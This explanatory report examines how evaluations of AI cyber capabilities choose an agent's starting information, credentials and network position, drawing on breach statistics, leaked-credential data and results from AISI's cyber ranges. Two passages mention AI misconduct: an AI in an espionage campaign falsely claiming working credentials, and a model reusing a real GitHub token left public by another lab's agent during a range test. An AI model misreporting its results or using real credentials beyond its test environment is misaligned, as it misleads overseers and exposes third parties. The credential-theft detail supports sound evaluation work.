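# Realism of simulated attacker reconnaissance in evaluations of AI cyber capabilities

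## Cyber ranges, reconnaissance and the starting point of a test

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where people can practise or measure attacks without touching real systems. Universities, companies and government agencies use ranges to train security staff and test defences. AI evaluators now also put language models in them to measure how much of an attack a model can carry out without human help. SpecterOps, a security firm that builds ranges, says on its sales page *Cyber Ranges for AI* that government agencies use the results to judge whether a model threatens national security, and that AI companies use them to help decide whether a model is safe to deploy.

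Before an agent's first action in a range, the evaluator has to decide what the agent will know and where it will start. The agent may receive only a goal, or it may also receive a password, a list of staff, a map of the network, or control of a machine already inside the network. Whatever it receives is the starting information of the test, which determines which parts of an attack the agent must carry out itself.

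### What a range contains

Definitions of a range differ in how much of the outside world they include. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US standards agency, describes a copy of an organisation's network, tools and applications together with a simulated internet, which can include web pages and email. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses narrower ranges. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities that experts have arranged into chains of attack steps, which "begin at the point of initial network access". An agent could read the organisation's website before attacking in the kind of range NIST describes, but AISI's ranges start after that stage.

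Cyber ranges have long been used to train people. AISI began building its own for AI models because it had found the limits of a simpler test, the capture-the-flag puzzle, in which an agent scores by returning a string of characters, the flag, hidden on a vulnerable server. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes a typical puzzle as a few Linux containers on a flat network, where every container is visible to every other and a quick scan reveals everything. Such puzzles rarely include false trails or require extended exploration. Puzzle writers have good reason to leave exploration out, since it bores human players, but Ghanem suspected that it was among the bottlenecks most worth measuring in a model.

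A range puts firewalls between parts of the network, mixes operating systems, and places clues in one part that are useful only in another. It also contains decoys, which are machines that are not on any attack path. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, built eight ranges with 156 internal machines, of which 43 belong to an attack path and 113 are decoys.

Puzzles have also become too easy for the best models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's model succeeded on 73% of expert-level puzzles, when no model had completed any at that level a year before. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that such tests may be close to saturation. A high puzzle score is also weak evidence that a model can sustain a longer attack. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that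 do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence or recover from their own errors.

### How an agent works in a range, and how evaluators score it

An agent is a language model plus a program around it, often called a scaffold. The model can only read and write text, so the scaffold runs the commands it writes and returns the output as text. The commands run on an attack machine, a computer that the evaluators connect to the range and load with security tools. Many evaluators use Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with such tools. The evaluators begin by giving the agent a message with the objective and anything else they want it to know. The model might then write a command to list the machines within reach, read the list, pick one to examine, and continue until it reaches the objective, gives up or runs out of budget.

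Evaluators usually set the budget in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. AISI allows up to 100 million per run, which cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Liu and colleagues instead allow 500 steps and two hours for an attack inside a network, and give all six AI systems in their study the same attack machine.

Starting information gives an agent facts and also saves it tokens, which matters because its budget is finite. An agent that has to find one server among twenty uses tokens on the other nineteen. When Liu and colleagues examined failed runs, they found that agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness. An evaluator who names the right server leaves the agent those tokens for something harder.

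Two kinds of score are common. One is whether a run recovers a secret. In AISI's Zero Energy range, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the secret is the hash (a scrambled stored form) of one administrator's password. The other is the number of steps completed along a planned route. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps. AISI reported that in the April 2026 test, Claude Mythos Preview completed all of them in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22.

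Counting steps measures partial progress, which checking for a single secret cannot do, but the designers must know the route in advance. Zero Energy has no planted route, so there are no official steps to count. Liu and colleagues take a middle course by checking markers on each machine, which show which machines the agent controls and whether it has ordinary or full rights on each.

The starting point affects both scores. In a step count, it also determines which steps the scale includes, so if step one comes after the break-in, an agent can score 32 out of 32 without having broken in.

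### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion runs through roughly four stages:

- **Reconnaissance** is the gathering of information about a target, its systems and its people.
- **Initial access** is the step in which the intruder first gets into the target's systems. The machine or account that the intruder then controls is the foothold.
- **Lateral movement** is the passage from one compromised machine or account to others in the same network.
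- **The objective** is whatever the intruder came for, such as a file, a payment or control of a factory system.

The standard reference for these stages is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. It divides the sequence more finely, with separate entries for running malicious code, keeping a foothold and gaining higher permissions. MITRE's examples of initial access include targeted phishing and exploiting weaknesses in public web servers, and it notes that a foothold may be short-lived because somebody may change the password. MITRE's *Lateral Movement* describes intruders who explore the network to find their target, often passing through several systems and accounts on the way. Some install their own remote-control software, while others use legitimate credentials with the tools already on the machines, which can be stealthier.

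Reconnaissance is listed as the first stage of an attack, but it continues in later stages. An intruder who reaches an internal machine knows little about the network around it and has to start looking again. When Liu and colleagues categorized the actions of agents inside their ranges, reconnaissance and exploitation were the most common. The word "reconnaissance" can therefore mislead when it is used to describe a test. AISI describes The Last Ones as running from "initial reconnaissance" to full takeover, but its ranges begin with network access, so this can only be reconnaissance of a network the agent can already reach.

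An end-to-end test starts outside the target and leaves every stage to the agent, while an assumed-breach test starts after initial access, with the foothold supplied. Published evaluations use "end-to-end" loosely. AISI says that its ranges measure end-to-end attacks. Liu and colleagues also call for end-to-end evaluation, but they test only web exploitation and post-exploitation, not the other two stages in their diagram, reconnaissance and reporting. Anyone comparing results has to look up where each test began.

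Assumed breach comes from red teaming, in which an organisation hires professional attackers to test its defences. SpecterOps' *How We Think about Red Teaming* (2026) says the firm starts from an assumed breach because breaking in can use up a large part of an engagement without showing the client what would happen next. It argues that no organisation can keep every intruder out, so the time is better spent testing whether the defenders notice an intruder and respond.

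SpecterOps sells this service, but its reasoning is sound for a client with a security team. The reasoning applies only partly to AI evaluation. The ranges that AISI described in July 2026 had no active defenders, so testing the defenders' response cannot be the reason for skipping the break-in. Ghanem said the institute skipped it because there are many ways to get initial access and it wanted to know what a model could do afterwards. That justifies leaving the break-in out of a test, but it isn't evidence that a model could break in.

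### Where intruders get their information

MITRE ATT&CK's entry on reconnaissance includes two kinds of technique. Some are defined by what the intruder wants to know, such as the victim's machines and their software, staff names and email addresses, the network's layout, the outside firms with a connection into it, and the organisation's working hours. Others are defined by where the intruder looks. The places matter more for a simulation, because somebody has to build each of them.

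Active scanning means sending network traffic to the victim's systems to see what responds. A range can reproduce this well, since a simulated server responds to a scan much as a real one would. Scanning is also difficult enough to be worth testing, and a hint that points to the right page removes some of that difficulty. In Liu and colleagues' web applications, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions from the start page and 11% of those six interactions away.

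Open-source intelligence is information from public sources. The sources MITRE lists include social media, search engines, public code repositories, the victim's own website, registers of internet domains and security certificates, and databases of past internet scans. Gathering most of this information involves no contact with the victim's network. It is laborious to simulate because nobody has written about an invented company, and no former employee has posted its configuration files by mistake. Evaluators can write such material themselves or leave it out. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet switched off.

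Attackers can use bought or leaked data from sources that are not open to everyone. MITRE's *Search Closed Sources* (2020) covers paid commercial databases and criminal markets, where the data can include staff contacts, credentials and details of the victim's infrastructure. Its example is LAPSUS$, a group that bought passwords and session tokens (the data that keeps a user logged in) on criminal forums. A range normally has no such market, so the evaluator must provide this data at the start if the agent is to have what a paying intruder would have.

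Another technique, which MITRE calls phishing for information, fits none of these groups. The intruder deceives an employee into revealing something useful. Testing this in a range requires people or convincing imitations of them, and Ghanem said in 2025 that AISI's ranges did not test whether a model could exploit a user.

### Three choices about the start

Whatever its source, starting information reaches the agent in one of three forms, and an evaluator chooses each of them separately.

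**Credentials** prove identity to a system, and include passwords, access tokens and keys. The agent may have none, an old password that may no longer work, or a login that the evaluator has checked. ATT&CK groups credentials with names and email addresses, under information about the victim's identity. They have their own heading here because, unlike names or email addresses, they let the holder into a system that accepts them.

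**Position** is where the attack machine sits in the network. It may be outside on a simulated internet, in the office network beside the staff computers, or next to the server that holds the objective. Position determines which machines the agent can reach directly.

**Knowledge of the target** is information that does not itself give the agent access, such as staff names, a network map, software versions, or the fact that a certain server has a known flaw. Liu and colleagues vary how much of it the agent receives. At the lowest level of their network tasks, the agent gets the address of the entry point. At the next level it also gets the network map, and at the highest it is told about specific weaknesses, sometimes including the location of a leaked credential. That location is a borderline case, since it is only knowledge until the agent fetches the credential.

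An evaluator can be strict about the credentials and information given to a model but generous about its starting position. In Zero Energy, the models had no credentials and no information beyond the objective, but an error in the range's router gave them what AISI, as quoted by Mathur, called "a position of assumed compromise".

### One company, four starts

Suppose evaluators invent a firm, Larkmoor Pumps, with 300 employees. It has a public website and a gateway through which staff log in from home. The gateway leads to an office network, and a second firewall separates the office network from an engineering network, where one server holds the drawings of an unreleased pump. The agent's objective is to copy the drawings. The evaluators build all of this, with a small simulated internet around it, and consider four ways to begin the test.

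| Start | Credentials | Position | Knowledge | What it removes from the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | None | Outside | The firm's name and the objective | Nothing |
| Briefing | None | Outside | Also the firm's internet-facing systems, their software and the names of its IT staff | Most of the reconnaissance from outside |
| Leaked password | An accounts clerk's password, four months old | Outside | The firm's name and the objective | The search for a credential, and so part of reconnaissance and perhaps most of initial access |
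| Inside login | A working employee login | A computer in the office network | The firm's name and the objective | All reconnaissance from outside, and initial access |

If the agent is given only the goal, the test is end-to-end. The agent has to find out that the gateway exists, get through it, work out where the engineers keep their files and get past the second firewall.

The briefing lets the agent skip discovery, but the agent still has to break in. If the evaluators also say that the gateway's software has a known flaw, the agent no longer has to find a way in and only has to exploit that flaw.

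The leaked password may make initial access easier, but how much easier depends on details that a short description of the test might omit. The clerk may have changed the password, or the gateway may also require a second proof of identity, such as a code from her phone (multi-factor authentication). Either would stop the agent from logging in with the leaked password alone. If the evaluators have made sure that the password works and that nothing else is required, the agent only has to find the right login page.

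Starting with the inside login is an assumed breach. The agent still has to explore, because the clerk's computer has no map of the engineering network, but it doesn't have to get past the gateway. A model that fails every time when given only the goal might copy the drawings every time when it starts with the login. Both results would be correct, but a headline saying only that the model had "compromised Larkmoor" would describe the second result and omit that the model was given a login.

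The machines, firewalls, software and staff accounts at Larkmoor are the same in all four tests, so an inspector who compared the range with a real pump manufacturer would rate it equally realistic each time. But a range with realistic machines can still be unrealistic in what the agent is given at the start, so judging realism by the network alone is inadequate. Discussion of realism tends to focus on the machines. When AISI listed what made its ranges easier than real networks, it named missing defenders, missing defensive tools and the lack of any penalty for setting off alarms. RAND also asks for active defenders.

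An unrealistic starting point can make the score too high or too low. Larkmoor's evaluators might give the model a login that needs no second factor, on a computer that can reach the engineering server directly, and credit it with an attack that few intruders would have the access to attempt. Or they might give it only the goal, with no simulated internet to search and no stolen password to buy. They might then record a failure at the gateway, even though a real intruder with the same model would have bought the clerk's password and logged in.

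## Leaked and stolen credentials

A real intruder would have to find the Larkmoor clerk's password among the data it was leaked with, and the password might no longer work. An evaluator who writes one working password into a test removes both difficulties for the agent. How much easier this makes the test depends on how hard real leaked credentials are to find and how often they still work. Security firms have published a good deal of data on leaked credentials.

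### Where stolen credentials come from

Many stolen credentials come from infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords and session data from a person's computer. The resulting file, called an infostealer log, can cover every account the person logged into from that computer, so it may include a login for their employer's gateway along with their bank and shopping accounts. Someone who reads work email on a family laptop can lose a company password this way, and the company's security team cannot see that laptop. A stolen session token can also let a thief into an account that is already logged in, without the password or second factor.

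Old breach collections are lists of usernames and passwords stolen from websites, sometimes many years ago. Because the passwords were set for those websites rather than for the employer's gateway, they are useful mainly where people have reused them.

Programmers also leave credentials in public code by accident. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that they added 28.65 million new secrets to public code on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, in 2025, 34% more than the year before. A secret here is a password, a certificate or a key that one program uses to identify itself to another. Many secrets belong to programs, which cannot receive login codes by phone.

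Some attackers collect secrets from programmers' machines in bulk. In the Shai-Hulud 2 attack, malicious code in shared software packages searched the computers that installed them. GitGuardian analysed the data from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets.

In phishing, the intruder gets the credential from its owner or from someone who can change it. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response firm, describes a group that called help desks, impersonated employees, and asked for password resets and changes to multi-factor authentication settings. A password reset this way is only minutes old when the intruder gets it, and the intruder may also control the second factor.

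The clerk's "leaked password" could have come from any of these sources. A password from an old breach collection would probably be for some other site, while one obtained through a call to the help desk would almost certainly work. If evaluators write only that the agent had a leaked password, readers can't tell which source they had in mind.

### How often a stolen credential opens an intrusion

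Two annual reports give statistics on how intrusions begin. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, nearly all of them between November 2024 and October 2025. Almost a hundred organisations contributed cases, including forensics firms, law enforcement agencies and insurance brokers. *M-Trends 2026* covers targeted attacks that Mandiant's own staff investigated in 2025, in more than 500,000 hours of work.

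| First step of the intrusion | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Phishing messages | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Live deception, often by phone | 6% | 11% |
| Foothold that another intruder had made | No separate figure | 10% |

The percentages are based on different sets of cases. Verizon leaves out breaches that staff caused by mistake or by misusing their access. Mandiant counts only the investigations in which it could identify the attacker's first step.

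Both firms also found that stolen credentials were a less common first step than a year earlier, when Verizon's figure was 22% and Mandiant's was 16%. About three points of Verizon's nine-point drop come from a change in counting. Verizon began to count pretexting, a live exchange in which the intruder talks somebody into helping, as a separate first step, and many of those cases also involve a stolen login. Without the new category, its figure for credentials would have been 16%.

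Mandiant's share is probably lower more because of the choice of cases than because of the dates, which explain little since the two periods overlap by ten months. Verizon gathers data in bulk from large public extortion campaigns and from the activity of ransomware groups, who attack many organisations of every size. Mandiant's data comes from targeted attacks on the organisations that hire it.

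Mandiant's categories matter at least as much. It generally uses "stolen credentials" for cases in which the first sign of the intrusion is a login with a valid account. If the intruder got a password by phoning an employee, the case counts as voice phishing. If another criminal had already broken in, perhaps with a stolen password, and passed the access on, it counts as prior compromise. Bribing an employee for a login counts as an insider threat. Adding voice and email phishing to stolen credentials gives 26%, but that overestimates password theft, because some phishing delivers malware and some persuades the victim to approve an application.

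The closest real counterpart to a test that starts outside with a leaked password makes up somewhere between a tenth and a sixth of intrusions. That is a substantial minority, but software flaws account for many more, so a leaked password would be a poor choice for an evaluator who wants one scenario to represent intrusions in general.

Verizon found that intruders used stolen credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, three times the share in which they used them as a first step. For example, an intruder may enter through a flaw in a web server and then collect an administrator's password from the machine behind it. An agent that finds and uses a password during a test is therefore doing what intruders often do, so evaluators have good reason to put credentials inside a range even when the agent starts with none.

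Verizon also looked for leaks that came before ransomware attacks. About 73% of the ransomware victims in that analysis had suffered a credential leak within the year. Of those, half had suffered one in the 95 days before their names appeared on a list of victims. Verizon uses the word "pipeline" in a heading, but the timing alone cannot show how many of the leaks led to attacks. Small organisations in the same data had a median of seven leaks a year, and larger ones about 20. Seven leaks spread evenly over a year come about 52 days apart, so an organisation with that many would have one in any 95-day period, whether or not it was attacked. Some of the leaks surely did lead to ransomware, since a criminal can use a leaked login or sell it.

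### The Snowflake thefts of 2024

Snowflake is a cloud service for storing and analysing company data. From April 2024 or earlier, a group that Mandiant calls UNC5537 used stolen credentials to log into Snowflake customers' accounts. The group downloaded the customers' data, demanded money and advertised the data on criminal forums. Mandiant's Charles Carmakal told Computer Weekly that it reached more than 100 customers. Mandiant traced every incident it handled in the campaign to customers' own compromised credentials, according to Dark Reading's *Snowflake Cloud Accounts Felled by Rampant Credential Issues*.

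The passwords came mostly from infostealer infections on computers that Snowflake did not own. Some of these computers belonged to contractors, who also used them for personal activities, according to SecurityWeek. UNC5537 collected the passwords from several earlier infostealer campaigns, so it did not have to infect the computers itself. Dark Reading notes that such credentials are often sold or given away on the dark web.

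TechRepublic's *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion* dates the earliest stolen passwords to November 2020, nearly three and a half years before the campaign began. They still worked because nobody had changed them. The affected accounts also had no multi-factor authentication and no network allow list, a setting that accepts logins only from approved internet addresses. A new password would have made the stolen one useless, and a second factor or an allow list would probably have stopped a thief who had the correct password. All three precautions were missing at more than 100 companies.

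According to TechTarget, Mandiant and Snowflake found that at least 79.7% of the accounts the thieves used had earlier credential exposure. This figure covers only accounts that the thieves got into, so it can't be used to estimate how many leaked Snowflake passwords still worked. That would require a count of the logins that failed.

Customers seem to have learned from the thefts. In a later snapshot of cloud accounts, Verizon found that 14% of organisations had a Snowflake administrator account without multi-factor authentication, compared with 37% on services that rent out computing infrastructure. An evaluator who copies the 2024 case into a range today would be simulating a kind of customer that has become less common.

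Larkmoor's four-month-old password is newer than those in these cases. The target may be less realistic than the password. UNC5537 collected credentials for many companies and stole from those where the credentials worked. A range usually contains one company, which the evaluators chose beforehand, so the agent cannot move on to another when the password fails.

### How many leaked secrets still work

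GitGuardian retested a set of secrets that it had found in public code in 2022 and confirmed as working at the time. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and just over 64% still worked in January 2026.

Newer secrets have had less time to stop working, so more of them still work. Of the working secrets from 2023, 66% were still valid, and GitGuardian gives 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. Almost a quarter of the 2025 group had therefore stopped working within about a year at most, while the 2022 group lost only about six percentage points in all of 2025. Owners who replace a leaked key seem to do it early. A key that isn't replaced early may keep working for years, partly because replacing it can break the programs that depend on it.

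The 64% has a narrow base, however, because every secret in it worked when GitGuardian found it. A thief starts with the whole pile, including keys that were dead on arrival, and in whole piles the valid share is far lower:

- On the machines that the Shai-Hulud 2 attack searched, at least 3,760 of the 33,185 secrets still worked, or about 11%.
- In public configuration files that connect AI models to outside tools, 2,117 of 24,008 worked, or 8.8%.
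- On private code servers that their owners had exposed to the internet by mistake, 12% of 57,000 secrets worked. In exposed stores of Docker images, which are packaged programs ready to run, it was 15% of 23,000.

These shares are probably too low, because GitGuardian can test a secret automatically only if it recognises the service that the secret opens. Of the 80,000 secrets on the exposed servers and image stores, about 51,000 were generic ones that it cannot test, so nobody knows how many of them worked. The 10,000 or so known to work make up about a third of the remaining 29,000.

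The share of credentials that work also varies widely by type. On the exposed code servers, 47% of the credentials for cloud services worked, but only 2% of those for code repositories did. In the Docker images, the shares were 60% and 40%, respectively. An evaluator who wants a realistic share of working credentials has to specify their type and where the agent would have found them.

GitGuardian sells products that find and manage leaked secrets, so it has an interest in reporting alarming numbers. Its retest is still believable because checking whether a key opens a service gives a clear yes or no. The data consists mostly of keys and tokens for software, so it can't show what share of employees' passwords still work. Employees may change their passwords every few months or leave the firm. The Snowflake thefts show that an employee's password can still work after more than three years,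 but they don't show how often this happens.

### How evaluators plant a credential

Suppose Larkmoor's evaluators want to include a password in the test. The quickest way is to put it in the agent's opening message with the username. The agent then knows that the password matters, because the evaluators probably wouldn't have mentioned it otherwise, and only has to find the login page that accepts it.

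A range's designers could instead leave the password in a file on one of its machines, for example in a clerk's notes or an old maintenance script. This is a harder test because the agent has to search the machine, recognise the password among other text, and work out which account and system it belongs to. The scattered clues in AISI's ranges fit this method. So does the leaked credential in Liu and colleagues' ranges, except in their most generous setting, where the agent doesn't have to search for it.

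A whole scenario can also be built around a leaked credential. The evaluators might give the agent a leaked access token for Larkmoor's document store and ask it to find out what the token opens and use it to reach the drawings. The token has to work and help the agent reach the drawings, or the scenario cannot be solved. Such a test can measure well whether the agent understands permissions, which is a real skill, since a token may let its holder read only one folder. The test does not cover how the agent would have obtained the token.

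Of these methods, a file on a machine is the closest to what intruders find after they get in, but they often find more than one password in one file. GitGuardian reports that 44% of the machines in the Shai-Hulud 2 data held more than ten secrets, and that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine on average. Most of these machines were servers that build and test software automatically, so a clerk's computer may hold fewer secrets. GitGuardian also found at least one secret in 32.2% of companies' internal code repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Of the leaks it recorded inside companies, 28% were entirely outside code, in chat, ticketing and documentation tools.

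A range can therefore make credentials too hard to find as well as too easy. If the evaluators hide only one copy of a password, an agent that searches the wrong folder fails, though on a real machine it might have found one of seven other copies. Scattering more copies, together with dead passwords and keys for unrelated services, would correct both errors and take little more work than writing some files.

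Evaluators do not always control which credentials an agent can find. OpenAI reports that during an AISI range test with access to the open internet, its model GPT-5.6 Sol reused a real GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left publicly accessible.

### What a planted password leaves out

Planted passwords usually work, because if one fails by accident, the evaluators have wasted a run and learned nothing about the model. But the agent then never has to find out whether a credential is valid. This matters because in the espionage campaign that Anthropic labels GTG-1002, the AI claimed to have credentials that did not work. An agent with the same habit could do very well in a range where every password it finds is valid.

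The number of credentials also changes the task. With 500 pairs of usernames and passwords, the agent has to decide which belong to Larkmoor, which belong to people who still work there, and which of the firm's systems might accept them. A program can easily do some of this sorting, so it may add little difficulty for a capable model. But an evaluation that supplies only one pair can't test whether the model sorts well.

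Sorting leaked credentials depends partly on their age. An infostealer log may carry a date, and the names in it may match people who have since been promoted or have left. In a range, the evaluators may have created all the accounts in the same week, so there is no history to match against. Dates are easy to add, but to make them meaningful, evaluators have to decide which old passwords no longer work. GitGuardian's figures suggest that age is a weaker guide to this than one would expect, at least for software keys that still work after a year.

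A second login factor is harder to simulate fairly. If no account in the range has one, they all resemble the breached accounts of Snowflake's customers. Requiring one on every account may make the test harder than reality, because intruders have ways round a second factor that a range may not offer. The group that talked help desks into changing security settings relied on deceiving people, and Ghanem said that AISI's ranges did not test the exploitation of users. Real organisations fall between these extremes. In the cloud accounts of outside suppliers, Verizon found that owners fixed half of the cases of missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication within about a month, while roughly a third remained open. A range could copy that by protecting most accounts and leaving a few exposed.

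Trying stolen credentials also risks detection. Login systems commonly lock an account after several wrong passwords, and a burst of failures across many accounts may alert the security team, so a thief with 500 username and password pairs cannot safely try them all. The ranges that AISI described in July 2026, by contrast, had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. If evaluators put 500 pairs into such a range and ten of them work, an agent can try every pair and will get in. However carefully the evaluators made the 490 dead pairs, they would affect only the number of attempts.

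### An example with 500 leaked pairs

Suppose an intruder has bought 500 username and password pairs for Larkmoor. Most are for old accounts or have passwords that staff have since changed, and only ten still work. The intruder doesn't know which ten, and can try 20 pairs before the failures set off an alarm.

The first attempt fails with probability 490/500. If it does, 499 pairs remain, of which 489 are dead, so the second fails with probability 489/499. The chance that all 20 fail is the product of 20 such fractions, the last of which is 471/481:

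490/500 × 489/499 × … × 471/481 ≈ 0.66

The chance of at least one working login is therefore 1 − 0.66, or about 34%.

If eight of the ten accounts also require a code from the owner's phone, only two pairs are enough to log in. The same calculation with 498 useless pairs instead of 490 gives a chance of about 92% that all 20 attempts fail, and so about 8% that at least one succeeds. That is less than a quarter of the intruder's chance without the second factor, even though the same number of leaked passwords are correct.

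The table varies the other assumptions.

| Assumption | Pairs that let the intruder in | Attempts | Chance of at least one login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 of 500 | 20 | 34% |
| A second factor blocks eight accounts | 2 of 500 | 20 | 8% |
| The alarm comes later | 10 of 500 | 50 | 65% |
| A tenth of the pairs work | 50 of 500 | 20 | 88% |
| The intruder narrows the list to 100 without losing a good pair | 10 of 100 | 20 | 90% |
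| The same, with the second factor | 2 of 100 | 20 | 36% |
| No alarm | 10 of 500 | 500 | 100% |
| The evaluators supply one pair that they have checked | 1 of 1 | 1 | 100% |

The numbers are invented, but they show where a model's skill could matter. An intruder who can tell which 400 pairs to ignore raises the chance of success from 34% to 90% without any extra attempts. The intruder might do this by matching the names against the current staff, or by noticing that a group of passwords is for a system the firm has shut down. A language model may well be good at this. A test that supplies one checked pair doesn't measure this skill, so it can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it by making the start easier.

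The share of working pairs matters just as much. The example assumes 2%, well below the 9% to 15% that GitGuardian found in several sets of software secrets. At 10%, the intruder gets in 88% of the time, and supplying a working pair looks less generous. Without knowing the true share for employees' passwords, an evaluator cannot tell which case is more realistic, and would do better to test several values than to defend one.

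An agent's overall success rate depends on its chance of getting a working login. Suppose an agent that starts with one copies Larkmoor's drawings in 60% of runs. If it first had to get the login from the 500 pairs, and had no other way in, it would succeed in about 20% of runs, or about 5% if the login also required the second factor. These estimates are rough, since a real intruder who fails with the passwords may look for a software flaw, and one who succeeds may get a less useful account than the one the evaluators would have supplied.

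These chances are for one named company, but a thief in the position of UNC5537 doesn't need to get into Larkmoor in particular. With 500 pairs for each of 100 similar companies, and the second factor in place at all of them, the thief would expect to get into about eight. A test that begins with a working login fairly represents what happens next at those eight. Larkmoor's directors still need the 8% figure, because they want to know how likely their own company is to be one of them.

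## Starting with access to the network

In an assumed-breach test, the agent starts inside the network, so the question of whether a leaked password still works doesn't arise. SpecterOps begins its red-team exercises this way, and AISI does the same in its two best-documented ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a company with about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of a network). AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. According to TechInformed, the agent first explores, then exploits a web application, steals credentials and moves across the network. Next, it has to figure out how a compiled program works, exploit a command-and-control system (software that directs other machines remotely) and tamper with the automatic process that builds the company's software.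 Finally, it copies out the data.

Later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that completes 16 of the 32 steps has probably done less than half of the work.

AISI gives the agent access to the network and an instruction to attack it. The agent steals credentials only after its first exploration and the web exploit, so it apparently starts out able to reach some machines but has to find its first useful login itself. This is less access than the inside login provides in the Larkmoor example.

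Cooling Tower is shorter. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, which uses computers to run physical equipment. Cooling Tower also contains ordinary office IT, which the agent has to get through.

AISI published results for several models on The Last Ones in 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that AISI ran with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

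| Model | Reported | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | No complete run; 16 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 runs complete; 22 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 runs complete |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 runs complete |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 11 steps on average |
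| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 runs complete; 17 steps on average |

TechInformed reported that by the time of the Kimi test, the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two best had completed the range, one in six of its ten runs and the other in seven.

The first version of Mythos Preview never finished Cooling Tower. AISI cautioned that this did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the office part of the range. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version finished in 3 of 10 runs and was the first model to finish the range.

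With only ten runs per version, Mythos Preview's rise from three to six completions of The Last Ones could be luck. Randomly splitting the 20 results, 9 of them successes, into two groups of ten would produce a difference of three or more successes about 37% of the time. The later version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

AISI attached a condition to these results when it concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems "where access to a network has been gained". The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes a similar condition from the Kimi assessment, which found that the model could do this when directed to and "given initial network access". Both claims therefore exclude a whole stage of the attack, gaining access to the network.

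### The case for skipping the break-in

Ghanem said AISI started the agent inside the network because there are many ways to get in, and AISI wanted to know what a model would do next. Earlier in the same February 2025 talk, he said that AISI's cyber team had cut back on experiments with human subjects, such as trials of targeted phishing, because the evidence for that risk was already good enough to guide the team's priorities. Making the agent phish its way in would therefore have put effort into the part of the attack that AISI understood best. He also said that evaluators often have only a short time with a model before its release, which is a reason to spend that time on whatever they know least about.

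The variety of ways in also limits what evaluators can learn from a failed attempt. Suppose Larkmoor's evaluators build one way in, through a flaw in the gateway, and the agent fails to find it. They learn that the agent missed that flaw, but not whether it would have got in through a careless employee or an old password, and they have no result for anything behind the gateway. Starting the agent inside the network guarantees that every run produces some evidence about the later stages.

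Criminals divide the work at the same point. Access brokers break into organisations and sell the access to others, who may never have broken into anything themselves. The buyer begins roughly where an assumed-breach test begins. In Mandiant's figures, 10% of intrusions began from a foothold that another intruder had made. Some of those footholds may have been passed between partners without a sale, so the brokers' share could be lower. The 10% is still about as large as Mandiant's share for stolen credentials, which are widely accepted as a realistic starting point for a test.

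A model that cannot break into a network can still be harmful, because its user can buy access from a broker and leave the later stages to the model. The buyer pays to save time, and risks that the seller has lied about the access or that the victim has already closed it.

Sometimes an intruder doesn't have to pay for access. RAND observed one AI model using progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target, which saved time and money. RAND worries that organisations that only partly clean up after an incident give the next agent a head start.

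However, Ghanem's argument has weakened since he made it. It rested partly on how little was known in early 2025 about what models could do inside a network. By the summer of 2026, the best models were completing The Last Ones in more than half of their runs. On small networks without defenders, the stages AISI chose to measure are now better understood than the one it left out. AISI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since Mathur reports that the next version of Zero Energy will have one starting point outside the network and another inside.

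### What "access" leaves open

"Access to the network" can mean very different footholds. An intruder at Larkmoor might control the public web server, which can reach almost nothing else, or the accounts clerk's computer, or the computer of the IT administrator, whose account can change every other machine. These footholds differ in their privileges, their distance from the drawings, and how soon somebody would notice the intrusion.

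The overall chance of success is an average over these footholds, weighted by how often intruders get each one:

chance of success once inside = sum over all footholds of (share of intruders who get that foothold × chance of success from it)

Suppose that half of the intruders who get into Larkmoor land on the web server, 45% on a clerk's computer and 5% on the administrator's. Suppose also that an agent copies the drawings in 10% of runs that start on the web server, 40% of those that start on the clerk's computer and 90% of those that start on the administrator's. Its average success rate, weighted by where intruders land, is 0.50 × 10% + 0.45 × 40% + 0.05 × 90%, or 27.5%. An evaluator who tests only one foothold will report 10%, 40% or 90%, and "started with access" would be an accurate description of the agent in all three cases. If only a third of intruders get in, an intruder who starts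 outside has about a 9% chance of copying the drawings.

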